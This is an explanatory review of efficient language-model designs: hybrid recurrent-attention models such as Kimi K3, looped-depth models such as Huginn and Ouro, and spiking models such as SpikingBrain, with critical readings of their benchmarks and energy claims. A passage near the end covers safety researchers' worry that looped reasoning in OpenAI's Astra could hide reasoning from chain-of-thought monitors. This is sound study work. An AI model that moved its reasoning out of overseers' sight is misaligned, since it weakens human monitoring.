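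They trained each design at several sizes, with up to 1,000 training tokens per parameter. On ordinary text, all seven reached almost the same loss. On LongPPL, a measure of how well a model predicts words using distant parts of a text, the designs differed widely early in training, but with enough training every hybrid approached the full-attention model's score.

Two further tests by Qiao and colleagues explain why. In the first, they limited either the attention layers or the lower-compute layers of trained hybrids to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the attention layers made long-text prediction much worse, while limiting the lower-compute layers changed little, even when those layers were recurrent and could in principle carry information from any distance. In the second, they hid a fact in a long text and trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify it from the model's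 internal numbers. Accuracy rose almost entirely at attention layers in the middle of the network.

They think attention does the long-range remembering, and the layers that use less compute mostly affect how quickly attention learns to do it. A window of 2,048 tokens slowed learning the most. Nearby text was enough to predict most words, so the attention layers had little pressure to learn to look further back. They also found that removing position codes from the attention layers of a small-window hybrid clearly improved its handling of long texts, as it did in Kimi Linear.

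If this holds for K3, the 69 recurrent layers are mainly a way to process nearby text with little compute, and most of K3's memory for distant events sits in its key-value cache. K3 would then be weak evidence for recurrence as a form of long-term memory, though still good evidence that a model needs far less attention than a transformer has. The finding may not fully apply to K3. The models studied had at most 104 million parameters in the main analysis, or 477 million in a check on two designs, not counting the tables that convert tokens into vectors. Half of their layers were attention, compared with a quarter in K3, and a model with less attention may have to store more in its recurrent state. The study also did not include Kimi Delta Attention.

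Kimi Linear's results at 128,000 tokens seem to conflict with the study, since changing its recurrent layer changed the long-text scores. Both could be right, because Kimi Linear saw only about 29 training tokens per parameter, or about 470 per active parameter, and may have been at a stage where the choice of lower-compute layer still matters. Commercial models are also trained for a limited time, so a layer that helps attention learn faster can be useful even if its advantage would eventually disappear. The disagreement over ordinary text is harder to resolve. Merrill and colleagues found that a hybrid needed fewer tokens than a transformer, while Qiao and colleagues found no difference at overlapping sizes.

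### Other large hybrid models

Several other developers have adopted similar mixtures. The table counts only layers that combine information across tokens, so it leaves out the feed-forward layers between them.

| Model | Total parameters | Recurrent layer | Share of layers that are recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 of 93 (74%) |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 456 billion | Lightning attention | 70 of 80 (88%) |
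| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 80 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 in 4 (75%) |
| Nemotron-H 56B (Nvidia) | 56 billion | Mamba-2 | 54 of 64 (84%) |

Raschka notes that GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, also combines Kimi Delta Attention with compressed and sparse attention. The three delta-rule designs in the table all use about three recurrent layers per attention layer, as does Olmo Hybrid. Some of this agreement is probably imitation, and there was little difference between one recurrent layer and three in the small trial behind Moonshot's choice.

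All of these models have published weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which scored above K3 in July, contain any recurrent layers.

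## Huginn: a model that reasons by repeating its own layers

Kimi K3 and the other hybrids use recurrence to store less of the past. Huginn uses recurrence over depth, which adds computation by passing each token through the same layers several times. The model can therefore think longer by repeating the layers more times, without writing more text. Researchers in Maryland and Tübingen and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory released Huginn in February 2025 and describe it as the first such language model at its scale. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens.

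### One block, many passes

Huginn has eight transformer layers in three groups. The first two layers, P, turn the input tokens x into vectors e. The middle four form the recurrent block R, and the last two, C, turn the result into probabilities p for the next token:

e = P(x)

s_0 = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i from 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

The state s holds 5,280 numbers for each token, and r is the number of loops. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

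The state starts from random numbers, and the block receives e again on every loop. An old method for finding square roots shows why this can work. It finds the square root of 2 by starting from any positive guess s and repeatedly replacing s with the average of s and 2/s.

| Loop | First guess 1 | First guess 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.4167 | 1.7204 |
| 3 | 1.4142 | 1.4415 |
| 4 | 1.4142 | 1.4145 |
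| 5 | 1.4142 | 1.4142 |

Both columns reach the same answer because the 2 enters the calculation at every step. If it entered only through the first guess, the result would depend on where the calculation started. Geiping and colleagues make the same argument using gradient descent.

Each loop in this example improves a guess at the final answer. A written chain of thought usually finds an intermediate result and builds on it, such as finding 17 and then 34 for (9 + 8) × 2. Either process would make accuracy rise with the number of loops, so researchers have had to look inside the model to find out which one Huginn uses.

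Huginn normally starts each new token from fresh random numbers, so the state does not pass from one token to the next, though attention still carries information between them. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores separate keys and values for every loop, so the key-value cache grows with the number of loops. At 32 loops, Huginn would fill 132 layers' worth of cache instead of eight. Geiping and colleagues found that they could keep only four loops' worth and overwrite the rest. Huginn scored 5.86 on a conversation test with this limit and 5.63 without it.

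A variant of Huginn starts each token from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two loops per token. This makes the model recurrent over the sequence as well.

### Training with a random number of loops

Geiping and colleagues wanted to choose the number of loops after training, so they trained the model on each small batch of text with a random number of loops. The average was 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. To save memory, they sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops. The training data came from public sources and leaned heavily towards code and mathematics.

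Two earlier attempts failed. In the first, each loop made the vectors for different tokens more alike, until the model had the same internal state for every token in a text. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state it received from the previous loop, and 32 loops did no better than one. Changes to the normalization and a much lower learning rate fixed both problems. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes such models as generally fragile and hard to train.

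### Accuracy and the number of loops

The table gives accuracy in percent on four multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score about 25 on each of them.

| Loops | SciQ (science facts) | ARC Challenge (harder school science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | MMLU (academic knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 24.9 |
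| 16 | 93.6 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Scores on SciQ stop improving by 16 loops, while those on the other tests are still rising at 32. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn scored 0 with one loop and 34.8 with 32, writing out its steps in both cases. It is less certain where scores on each test level off, because a chart in the same paper shows HellaSwag near its peak after eight loops, which does not match the scores above.

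To check how much of this comes from looping, Geiping and colleagues trained a version that passes through the middle block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, it scored 1.8 on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 9.0. But the single-pass version ran each token through only eight layers, against an average of about 132 for the looped model. The comparison therefore shows that Huginn uses its loops, but not that looping is a better use of computation than running a larger ordinary model.

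On that question Huginn's results are weak. Training it took about as much computation as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters, and it reached its best scores when using as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. Yet its quality was roughly that of OLMo-7B, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's later OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on five times as much text as Huginn, scored 60.6 on MMLU and 61.9 on GSM8K, against Huginn's 31.4 and 34.8.

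Looping also gives a model no extra room to store facts. Huginn's score on a science quiz rose from 38.2 to 49.2 when each question came with a relevant fact, while the score of Amber, a transformer with twice as many parameters, rose only from 41.0 to 46.0. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which reusing layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics.

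Huginn can also stop looping early, once its prediction is nearly identical to the one from the previous loop. Stopping early barely changed its conversation score (5.56 against 5.63). The model used 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics, so the number of loops is not a simple count of the reasoning steps in a question.

### Whether the loops reason step by step

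Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested Huginn on arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers and told it to answer immediately. It got 19% right. They chose 67 problems it got right in which the intermediate result and the final answer were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They then converted the model's state after each loop into a ranking of possible next tokens. If the loops worked step by step, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7.

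That did not happen. Both numbers climbed quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer was generally ahead. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, possibly because the model was rechecking its answer. The method has limits, because when Lu and colleagues decoded the same internal state in two ways, one gave digits and the other gave unrelated words, such as "unity" and "friendships". They do not rule out step-by-step reasoning in a form that their tools cannot detect.

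*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a newer probe, found a similar pattern. When Huginn was given the sentence "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Tokyo was the top-ranked answer by the second or third loop and stayed readable in the state through all 16. In Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, by contrast, the state lost the answer at the end of each loop and the next loop computed it again. In both models, harder questions took longer to settle. This looks more like the square-root method than like a chain of separate steps, but one question solved in two loops is weak evidence about problems that need twenty steps.

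The most direct evidence is Huginn's accuracy without written reasoning. Lu and colleagues ran it on GSM8K with the instruction to give only the answer:

| Loops | GSM8K, answer only (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 4.8 |
| 32 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 4.7 |
| 256 | 4.6 |

When Huginn could write out its steps, it scored 24.9 under strict marking and 38.1 under lenient marking. Writing them out also took more computation. A 100-token solution at 64 loops takes 26,000 layer passes, while a single answer token at 256 loops takes 1,028. But accuracy stopped rising at about 32 loops, so more looping would probably not have closed the gap.

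Loops and text seem to serve different functions in Huginn. It can't solve the problems with one loop, even when it writes out its steps, or with 256 loops when it doesn't.

### Coconut and the tiny puzzle models

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and co-workers introduced in December 2024, hides the reasoning in another way. For some steps it writes no token and feeds the model's final internal vector back in as the next input. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that each of these hidden steps takes up a position in the input, as a written token would, while repeating layers leaves the input the same length. Coconut therefore keeps the form of a chain of thought but hides steps in it, whereas Huginn adds computation to each step.

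The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, which Raschka describes, combines the previous token's final vector with the newly written token. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this shortened written solutions to mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the model learned to follow instructions.

Much smaller looped networks have attracted attention for their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples. It combines a slowly updating module with a quickly updating one, and an outer loop feeds its result back in for further refinement. Kellogg (2025), in *HRM confirmed by ARC-AGI team, but also dismissed as non-generalizable*, relays the claim that it beat OpenAI's o3-mini.

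ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* does not count the second score as meaningful progress. The team then removed or replaced parts of the model to see which ones mattered. According to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of the work, the two-speed hierarchy added little over a transformer of similar size, and the outer loop accounted for most of the performance. Kellogg is more critical, saying that the outer loop helped mainly during training and that the model mostly memorised answers.

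The Tiny Recursive Model drops the hierarchy but keeps the refinement, using a single network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly updates a draft answer and a separate internal state. ARC Prize credits it with about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and gave it first place in its 2025 paper awards. The repetition may again matter less than it appears to. In tests, the released model reached most of its ARC-AGI-1 accuracy after the first round of refinement, and it scored zero when the label identifying each puzzle was missing or wrong. *Solve the Loop* adds that enlarging such models can make them worse. These results are impressive for networks so small, but they are not evidence that looping lets a general language model reason.

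### Looped language models in 2026

Later looped models have used fewer loops than Huginn. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, note that open models of this kind are still few and small, and that most have been trained only to predict text. Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B, which came out in July 2026, are exceptions.

| Model | Parameters | Layers stored | Usual number of loops | Layers applied per token |
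|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 (4 of them looped) | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers stopped at two loops because more loops brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. With so few loops, the main benefit is that the model needs fewer parameters. *Looped World Models* (2026) says Ouro uses its parameters two to three times as efficiently as an ordinary model.

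Huginn was also meant to let users run more loops on harder problems. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls this scaling unreliable, and results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with that. They ran two Ouro models with four loops, the default, and with eight. Across eight tasks, the larger model's average pass rate rose from 76.1% to 77.0% and the smaller one's from 66.7% to 67.2%. The average length of the larger model's output barely changed, from 3,489 tokens with four loops to 3,459 with eight, while the smaller model's rose from 3,745 to 4,177. Many of the prompts hinted at the answer, so the pass rates are only a rough guide to ability, but the extra loops clearly did not replace writing.

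The fairest comparison with ordinary transformers is SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises. Its models run the middle half of their layers twice. The researchers narrowed the layers to offset the extra computation and added experts to restore the parameter count, so the looped and ordinary models matched in computation per token, parameters and cache size. At sizes up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same loss. Press accounts have given much larger figures, and Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites savings of 50% to 90% in computing power. Savings that large are closer to what studies have found for parameters. Repeating layers reduces the number of parameters but not the computation.

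None of these results shows a looped model matching a written chain of thought that uses the same compute. Huginn falls far short when it reasons without text, and Ouro-Thinking and Nanbeige still write out their reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) proposes a method called LOTUS to close this gap. It also cites work in which looped transformers solve problems with fewer runs of the model than a written chain needs, so looping may save compute. No general-purpose, commercial-scale model has demonstrated such a saving.

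### Whether a leading laboratory uses looping

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the only model from a leading laboratory reported to use recurrent depth. The technology publication The Information first reported this on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing the model, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos en* (2026). The Information said that Astra uses recurrent depth to a limited extent and that its chain of thought should remain readable. The report alarmed safety researchers, who rely on written reasoning to monitor models.

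Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. In a statement that Raschka reproduces, he said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A repeated layer adds to this depth just as a new one does, so the statement limits how much looping Astra can do. However, a model with more layers and no looping could also fit that description. Pachocki promised more details about the architecture later.

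Sources differ on whether this confirms that Astra uses looping. Kahn treats it as established and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it. Raschka thinks it highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it, and Wang and colleagues, writing in October, still call it speculation. Outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not published the model's weights. Astra probably repeats some layers a few times. It is unlikely to be a scaled-up Huginn, and Raschka attributes most of its gains to better training methods and data.

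The evidence about other laboratories is weaker. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. This Turkish news item relays TechCrunch's account of a report by The Information. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* describes OpenMythos, an outside project based on a guess that one of Anthropic's models has a looped design. Neither article is evidence that Anthropic or Google has released a looped model.

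## SpikingBrain: large language models with spiking neurons

Spiking language models replace the ordinary numbers passed between layers with short trains of spikes. A chip that does no work when no spike arrives could then run the model on much less energy. The largest model of this kind is SpikingBrain 1.0, released in September 2025, with up to 76 billion parameters. A smaller successor, SpikingBrain 2.0, followed in April 2026. Both come from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and they show that a team can convert an existing transformer, with little compute, into a model that reads long texts much faster. But the speed comes from linear attention rather than the spikes, and the energy saving has so far been calculated, not measured.

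### Two ways to get a trained spiking network

Because a spike has no useful derivative, researchers get a trained spiking network either by conversion or by direct training with a surrogate gradient.

Conversion means training an ordinary network first and then turning it into a spiking one. A neuron's firing rate stands in for an activation, the number a unit in an ordinary network passes on. To represent an activation of 0.63, a spiking neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 can receive an input of 0.63 at every step. It then fires 2 times in 4 steps (a rate of 0.5), 6 times in 10 (0.6) and 63 times in 100 (0.63). After T steps the error can be as large as 1/T, so each extra bit of precision requires twice as many steps. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, note that running for more steps also raises energy use.

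Direct training keeps the spikes from the start and replaces the missing derivative with an invented one. A simple choice is a triangle centred on the threshold:

surrogate slope = max(0, 1 − |H − threshold|)

H is the neuron's potential. With a threshold of 1, a neuron at 0.9 doesn't fire and its true slope is zero, but its surrogate slope is 0.9, so training can still adjust the weights that feed it. The surrogate slope is 0.2 for a neuron at 0.2 and zero for a neuron at 3. The network can learn to work well with a few time steps, so it doesn't need to run as long as a converted network. Training is harder, though, because it has to backpropagate through every time step, and the corrections are only approximate.

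SpikeGPT (2023), the usual starting point for spiking language models, used direct training. Its two versions had about 46 million and 216 million parameters and combined binary spikes with a simplified form of attention. According to Xu and colleagues, it reduced computation but was clearly limited in size and in the difficulty of the tasks it could handle.

### SpikingBrain 1.0

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) converts Alibaba's transformer Qwen2.5-7B, changing its attention layers before adding any spikes.

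The smaller of their two models, SpikingBrain-7B, has no full attention. Half of its layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 4,096 tokens. The other half use gated linear attention:

S_t = G_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

Each row of the memory matrix S has its own decay, held in G_t, as in Kimi Delta Attention, but the layer does not correct old values. Neither kind of layer needs more memory as the text grows.

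Each of SpikingBrain-76B's 28 layers runs linear attention in parallel with either full attention (4 layers) or sliding-window attention (24 layers). In 21 of the layers, Pan and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward network with 16 experts, of which one runs per token, plus a shared expert that always runs. They made the experts by copying the original feed-forward network, and training made the copies diverge. About 12 billion of the 76 billion parameters are active for any one token.

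The new layers could reuse the transformer's weights because linear attention multiplies the same queries, keys and values and omits only the softmax. Pan and colleagues then trained the models on about 150 billion more tokens. They used texts of 8,000 tokens for the first 100 billion, then texts of 32,000 and later 128,000 tokens for the rest.

They describe this as about 2% of the 10 trillion tokens that training from scratch usually takes. That is a fair measure of how much training it takes to adapt an existing model. But SpikingBrain inherited what Qwen2.5 had learned from 18 trillion tokens, so the result does not show that a spiking model can learn from less data.

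The training ran without interruption for more than two weeks on hundreds of C550 processors from MetaX, a Chinese chip company. The 7B model used 23.4% of the processors' theoretical peak, compared with 25.8% on Nvidia A800s in the same configuration. The comparison is relevant to export controls on chips.

Pan and colleagues tested the two models with different software, so the table gives the base model's scores twice. Higher is better.

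| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, second set-up | SpikingBrain-76B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.2 | 65.8 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 81.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| C-Eval (exams, in Chinese) | 81.6 | 69.8 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 44.0 | 43.3 | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 72.8 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

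The 7B model lost 8 to 12 points on the knowledge tests. The 76B model came much closer to its 7B base but still scored slightly below it on all five tests, while using more parameters per token. After instruction training, the two models scored 42.7 and 49.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints, far below the 73.2 scored by Qwen2.5's instruction-trained version.

A smaller experiment showed the familiar limit of a fixed-size memory. Pan and colleagues converted a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer to the 7B model's alternating design and tested whether it could find a sentence hidden in filler text. The converted model found the sentence 97% of the time in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, which its sliding window covers, but 44% of the time in texts of up to about 8,000 tokens. The version with full attention found it 98% of the time in the longer texts.

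### Spikes as a code for whole numbers

All of these scores come from versions of the models that use ordinary floating-point numbers. Pan and colleagues added the spikes afterwards, which took about an hour and a half on one processor for the 7B model.

They began with the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and simplified it. In their view its decay and reset make training complicated and unstable, and a fixed threshold leaves many neurons silent or overactive. In their version the "decay factor is eliminated" and the threshold adapts to the input:

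v_{t+1} = v_t − V_th s_t + x_{t+1}

V_th = mean(|x|) / k

Here v is the potential, s_t is the spike, x_t is the part of the input that arrives at step t, and x is the total. The setting k is normally 3, and a larger k lowers the threshold and produces more spikes. With no leak, the order in which the input arrives makes no difference, so "the temporal dimension can be collapsed into a single-step computation":

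spike count = round(x / V_th)

Suppose a layer has four units with activations of 0.3, −0.9, 0.1 and 2.3. Their average size is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.3.

| Activation | Spike count | Value it stands for | Spikes in a plain signed code | Spikes in a bitwise code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.9 | −3 | −0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 8 | 1 |

In the plain code, each spike is worth 1 or −1. In the bitwise code, a spike is worth 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and 8 at the fourth, as in binary notation. The four units fire 12 times in the plain code and 4 times in the bitwise code. The bitwise code saves even more time with fine-grained numbers. A number with 256 levels needs 255 steps in a code that counts only positive spikes, 128 with signed spikes and 8 with bits. The next layer adds up the weights of the units that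 fired, shifts each sum according to its place value and multiplies by the threshold once at the end.

SpikingBrain's spiking scheme is an efficient way to round numbers, but it has little in common with a neuron that accumulates input over time. Its time steps are virtual and occur within a single token, and the potential does not carry over to the next token, so the neuron retains no information from earlier tokens. The threshold depends on the average size of the activations, so the layer needs its whole input before any unit can fire. The code also uses negative spikes, which the firing rule in the paper's equation never produces. On a graphics processor, the software skips the spikes and multiplies the integer counts.

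Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) state in *SpikingBrain2.0* that "integer activations and sparse spiking events are mathematically isomorphic", so each can be converted into the other without loss. SpikingBrain's memory of a text is in its linear-attention matrices and its cache of recent tokens, and both would work the same way without spikes. It is best described as a linear-attention model whose activations are rounded and put in a format that an event-driven chip could use.

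Pan and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the simplified neuron keeps the essential features of a biological one. They also find brain-like features elsewhere in the design, such as a compressed memory that is constantly updated and experts that run only when needed. Kimi K3, which has no spikes, is equally brain-inspired by that standard.

Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. Together with 8-bit weights, the spike code lowered the 7B model's average over seven tests from 70.0 to 68.8, and the 76B model's from 73.0 to 71.3. A lower k uses fewer spikes but reduces accuracy more. The 7B model averaged 67.4 with k = 2 and 69.4 with k = 4.

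The abstract's figure of 69% sparsity is the share of empty slots when each unit's spike count is spread over three steps, not the share of silent units. For the 7B model, 18.4% of units fire no spikes for a given token, and the average unit fires 1.13 times.

### SpikingBrain 2.0

The second version keeps the spike code almost unchanged and rebuilds the attention layers. It has 5 billion parameters and is based on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer Alibaba transformer. Of its 36 layers, 26 are recurrent and use a form of Gated DeltaNet. Each recurrent layer divides its memory into several partitions, and every token reads and writes only the few that a small gate selects, so the memory can be larger without adding much work per token. Each recurrent layer also has a sliding window of 128 tokens.

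Nine other layers use block-sparse attention, which compares a query with the average key of each block of text and then runs exact attention over the best-matching blocks. The last layer keeps full attention. These ten layers still need a key-value cache that grows with the text, so the new model lacks the 7B model's fixed-size memory.

Pan and colleagues chose the nine layers by replacing one attention layer at a time with a recurrent one and measuring how much performance dropped on MMLU and on a long-text test. Replacing early layers hurt performance the most, so five of the nine are among the first seven layers.

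Retraining used about 14 billion tokens, compared with 150 billion for the first version. Over the first 3 billion, the new model learned to imitate the original transformer's outputs, which was enough to recover 96% of the transformer's MMLU score. The remaining 11 billion came from long documents, in sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. Including later training on instructions and reasoning, the conversion took about 4,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s.

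The table compares the model, before instruction training, with the transformer it came from and with SpikingBrain 1.0. All three versions run without spikes.

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SpikingBrain 2.0 (5B) | SpikingBrain 1.0 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.5 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 64.2 | 66.4 | 73.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.0 | 81.2 | 68.1 |
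| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 80.1 | 65.9 | 53.3 |
| RULER (retrieval from 32,000 tokens) | 85.6 | 50.9 | 17.2 |
| Average of all eight tests | 74.1 | 66.3 | 60.4 |

The paper's main comparison is with Qwen3-4B-Base, which averages 69.6 and makes the loss look smaller than a comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model that Pan and colleagues converted. The Instruct model's scores are in an appendix. The largest loss is on retrieval from long texts, the ability that a design for long inputs needs most. Part of the drop may have come from the model losing some of its ability to follow instructions during retraining. After instruction training, the gap on LongBench, another long-text test, was only 3 points (37.0 against 40.0).

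The model also struggled with hard mathematics, as Olmo Hybrid did. After training on written reasoning, it solved 33% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, while Qwen3's reasoning version solved 77%. Further training to imitate that version raised its score to 47%. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of equally hard training problems.

Adding the spike code and 8-bit weights lowered the average over another set of eight tests only from 63.9 to 63.5.

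### Measured and estimated speed

The abstract of the 2025 paper claims a speed-up of more than 100 times on inputs of 4 million tokens, measured by the time a model takes to read its input and produce the first token of its answer. The table gives the underlying times, all on Nvidia H100 processors.

| Model | Input (tokens) | Processors | Base transformer (seconds) | SpikingBrain (seconds) | Speed-up |
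|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (7B) | 256,000 | 8 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| 1.0 (7B) | 1 million | 32 | 27.9 | 1.1 | 26.5 |
| 1.0 (7B) | 4 million | 128 | not run | 1.1 | over 100 (estimated) |
| 2.0 (5B) | 1 million | 8 | 115.1 | 23.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 (5B) | 4 million | 32 | 470.5 | 46.5 | 10.1 |

Pan and colleagues could not run Qwen2.5 on 4 million tokens, so they estimated the roughly 100-fold speed-up by extending a curve fitted to shorter inputs. The estimate is reasonable, since continuing the growth between the two measured points gives about the same factor. The largest speed-up they measured for version 1.0 was 26.5-fold. At 4 million tokens they measured a 10.1-fold speed-up for version 2.0, which reads input more slowly because some of its layers still search the text.

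Spikes do not increase these speeds. Changing the attention layers in the 1.7-billion-parameter model cut the time to read 128,000 tokens from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds. Pan and colleagues list the same times with and without spikes, because a graphics processor handles the spike counts as integers.

The speedup is also much larger for reading input than for writing output. In a test on eight A100 processors with vLLM, SpikingBrain 2.0 took 9.0 milliseconds to write each token after an input of 128,000 tokens, while Qwen3-4B took 6.3. SpikingBrain was faster only at 512,000 tokens, taking 10.5 milliseconds against 11.8. Its smaller cache is a clearer advantage. Qwen3 ran out of memory at 4 million tokens, while SpikingBrain handled 10 million, though it needed almost two hours to read them.

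### How the theoretical energy figure is computed

The 2026 paper reports a theoretical energy reduction of "more than 40×" for version 1.0. The calculation in the 2025 paper compares the energy used in three formats by a basic neural network operation, which multiplies an activation by a weight and adds the result to a total. The energy figures, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), are published estimates for chips made with a 45-nanometre manufacturing process from the late 2000s.

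| Format | Energy per operation (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point multiply and add | 1.5 |
| 8-bit integer multiply and add | 0.23 |
| Spikes: 1.13 additions of an 8-bit weight, at 0.03 each | 0.034 |

Dividing 1.5 by 0.0339 gives 44. The published figure of 43.48 seems to come from rounding the saving to 97.7% before converting it into a ratio.

The factor of 44 is the product of two gains. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers saves a factor of 6.5, and ordinary networks can do that without spikes. Replacing the 8-bit multiplication with additions saves a further factor of 6.8, and only this gain comes from spiking.

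The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to fetch the weights from memory, which can easily exceed the energy of the arithmetic. If fetching a weight takes 1 picojoule in either design, the 8-bit network uses 1.23 picojoules per operation. The spiking network can skip the fetch for the 18.4% of units that are silent, so it uses 0.816 + 0.034 = 0.85 picojoules on average. Its advantage falls from a factor of 6.8 to 1.4. As fetching takes up more of the total energy, the spiking network's overall saving falls toward 18.4%.

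Pan and colleagues discuss this and other gaps in an appendix, where they say the estimates rest on "idealized assumptions regarding asynchronous hardware behavior". Memory chips deliver data in blocks, so a silent unit's weights often arrive with those of its neighbours. The estimates also omit the circuits that detect and route spikes, and the number of spikes varies between inputs.

The energy assumed for an addition is probably too low as well. An 8-bit adder cannot hold the sum of thousands of 8-bit weights, so a real chip needs wider adders. If a wider adder uses 0.1 picojoules instead of 0.03, the 8-bit operation uses 0.30 and the spiking one 0.113. The spiking operation's energy advantage over 8-bit arithmetic is then a factor of 2.7, even before counting the energy used by memory.

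For version 2.0, Pan and colleagues also designed a spiking circuit. They did not build a chip, but compared the circuit with a standard 8-bit design by simulating both at the level of logic gates, using real network inputs. At 500 megahertz, the spiking design drew 317 milliwatts and the standard one drew 593, or 1.9 times as much. The spiking design also needed 29% as much area as the standard one.

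Lower power does not always mean lower energy use, because energy is power multiplied by time. The spiking circuit takes in each number one bit at a time, over seven steps. If the standard circuit handles a number in one step, the spiking circuit draws about half the power for seven times as long, so it uses about 3.7 times as much energy. Pan and colleagues report power and area but not the energy per multiplication. Unless they matched the two designs for speed, the simulation does not show that spiking saves energy.

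### Other spiking language models of 2026

Xu and colleagues, several of whom are on the SpikingBrain team, convert existing transformers of 7 to 14 billion parameters into spiking models without retraining, apart from an optional step that makes the spikes sparser. They round each activation to a 4-bit number and encode it as spikes. With a range of 0 to 15, the numbers in one group of LLaMA2-7B's layers needed 15 steps and produced 7.5 spikes on average. Centring the range on zero and allowing negative spikes cut this to 8 steps and 1.8 spikes.

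Such coarse rounding does more damage than SpikingBrain's 8-bit code. On six common-sense and reading tests, LLaMA2-7B averaged 70.4 and the spiking version 66.4. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 73.2 to 70.5. (The paper prints 80.7 as the original model's average, but its six scores average 73.2.)

QuaRot, the usual 4-bit alternative without spikes, scored only 59.7 on the 7B model, much worse than the spiking version. The spiking version's advantage comes from how it rounds. Both methods mix the activations together before rounding so that no single number is much larger than the rest. Xu and colleagues do the mixing after the model has scaled each number by its learned importance, which keeps the rounding error from concentrating on the most important numbers. This order should help a network without spikes just as much.

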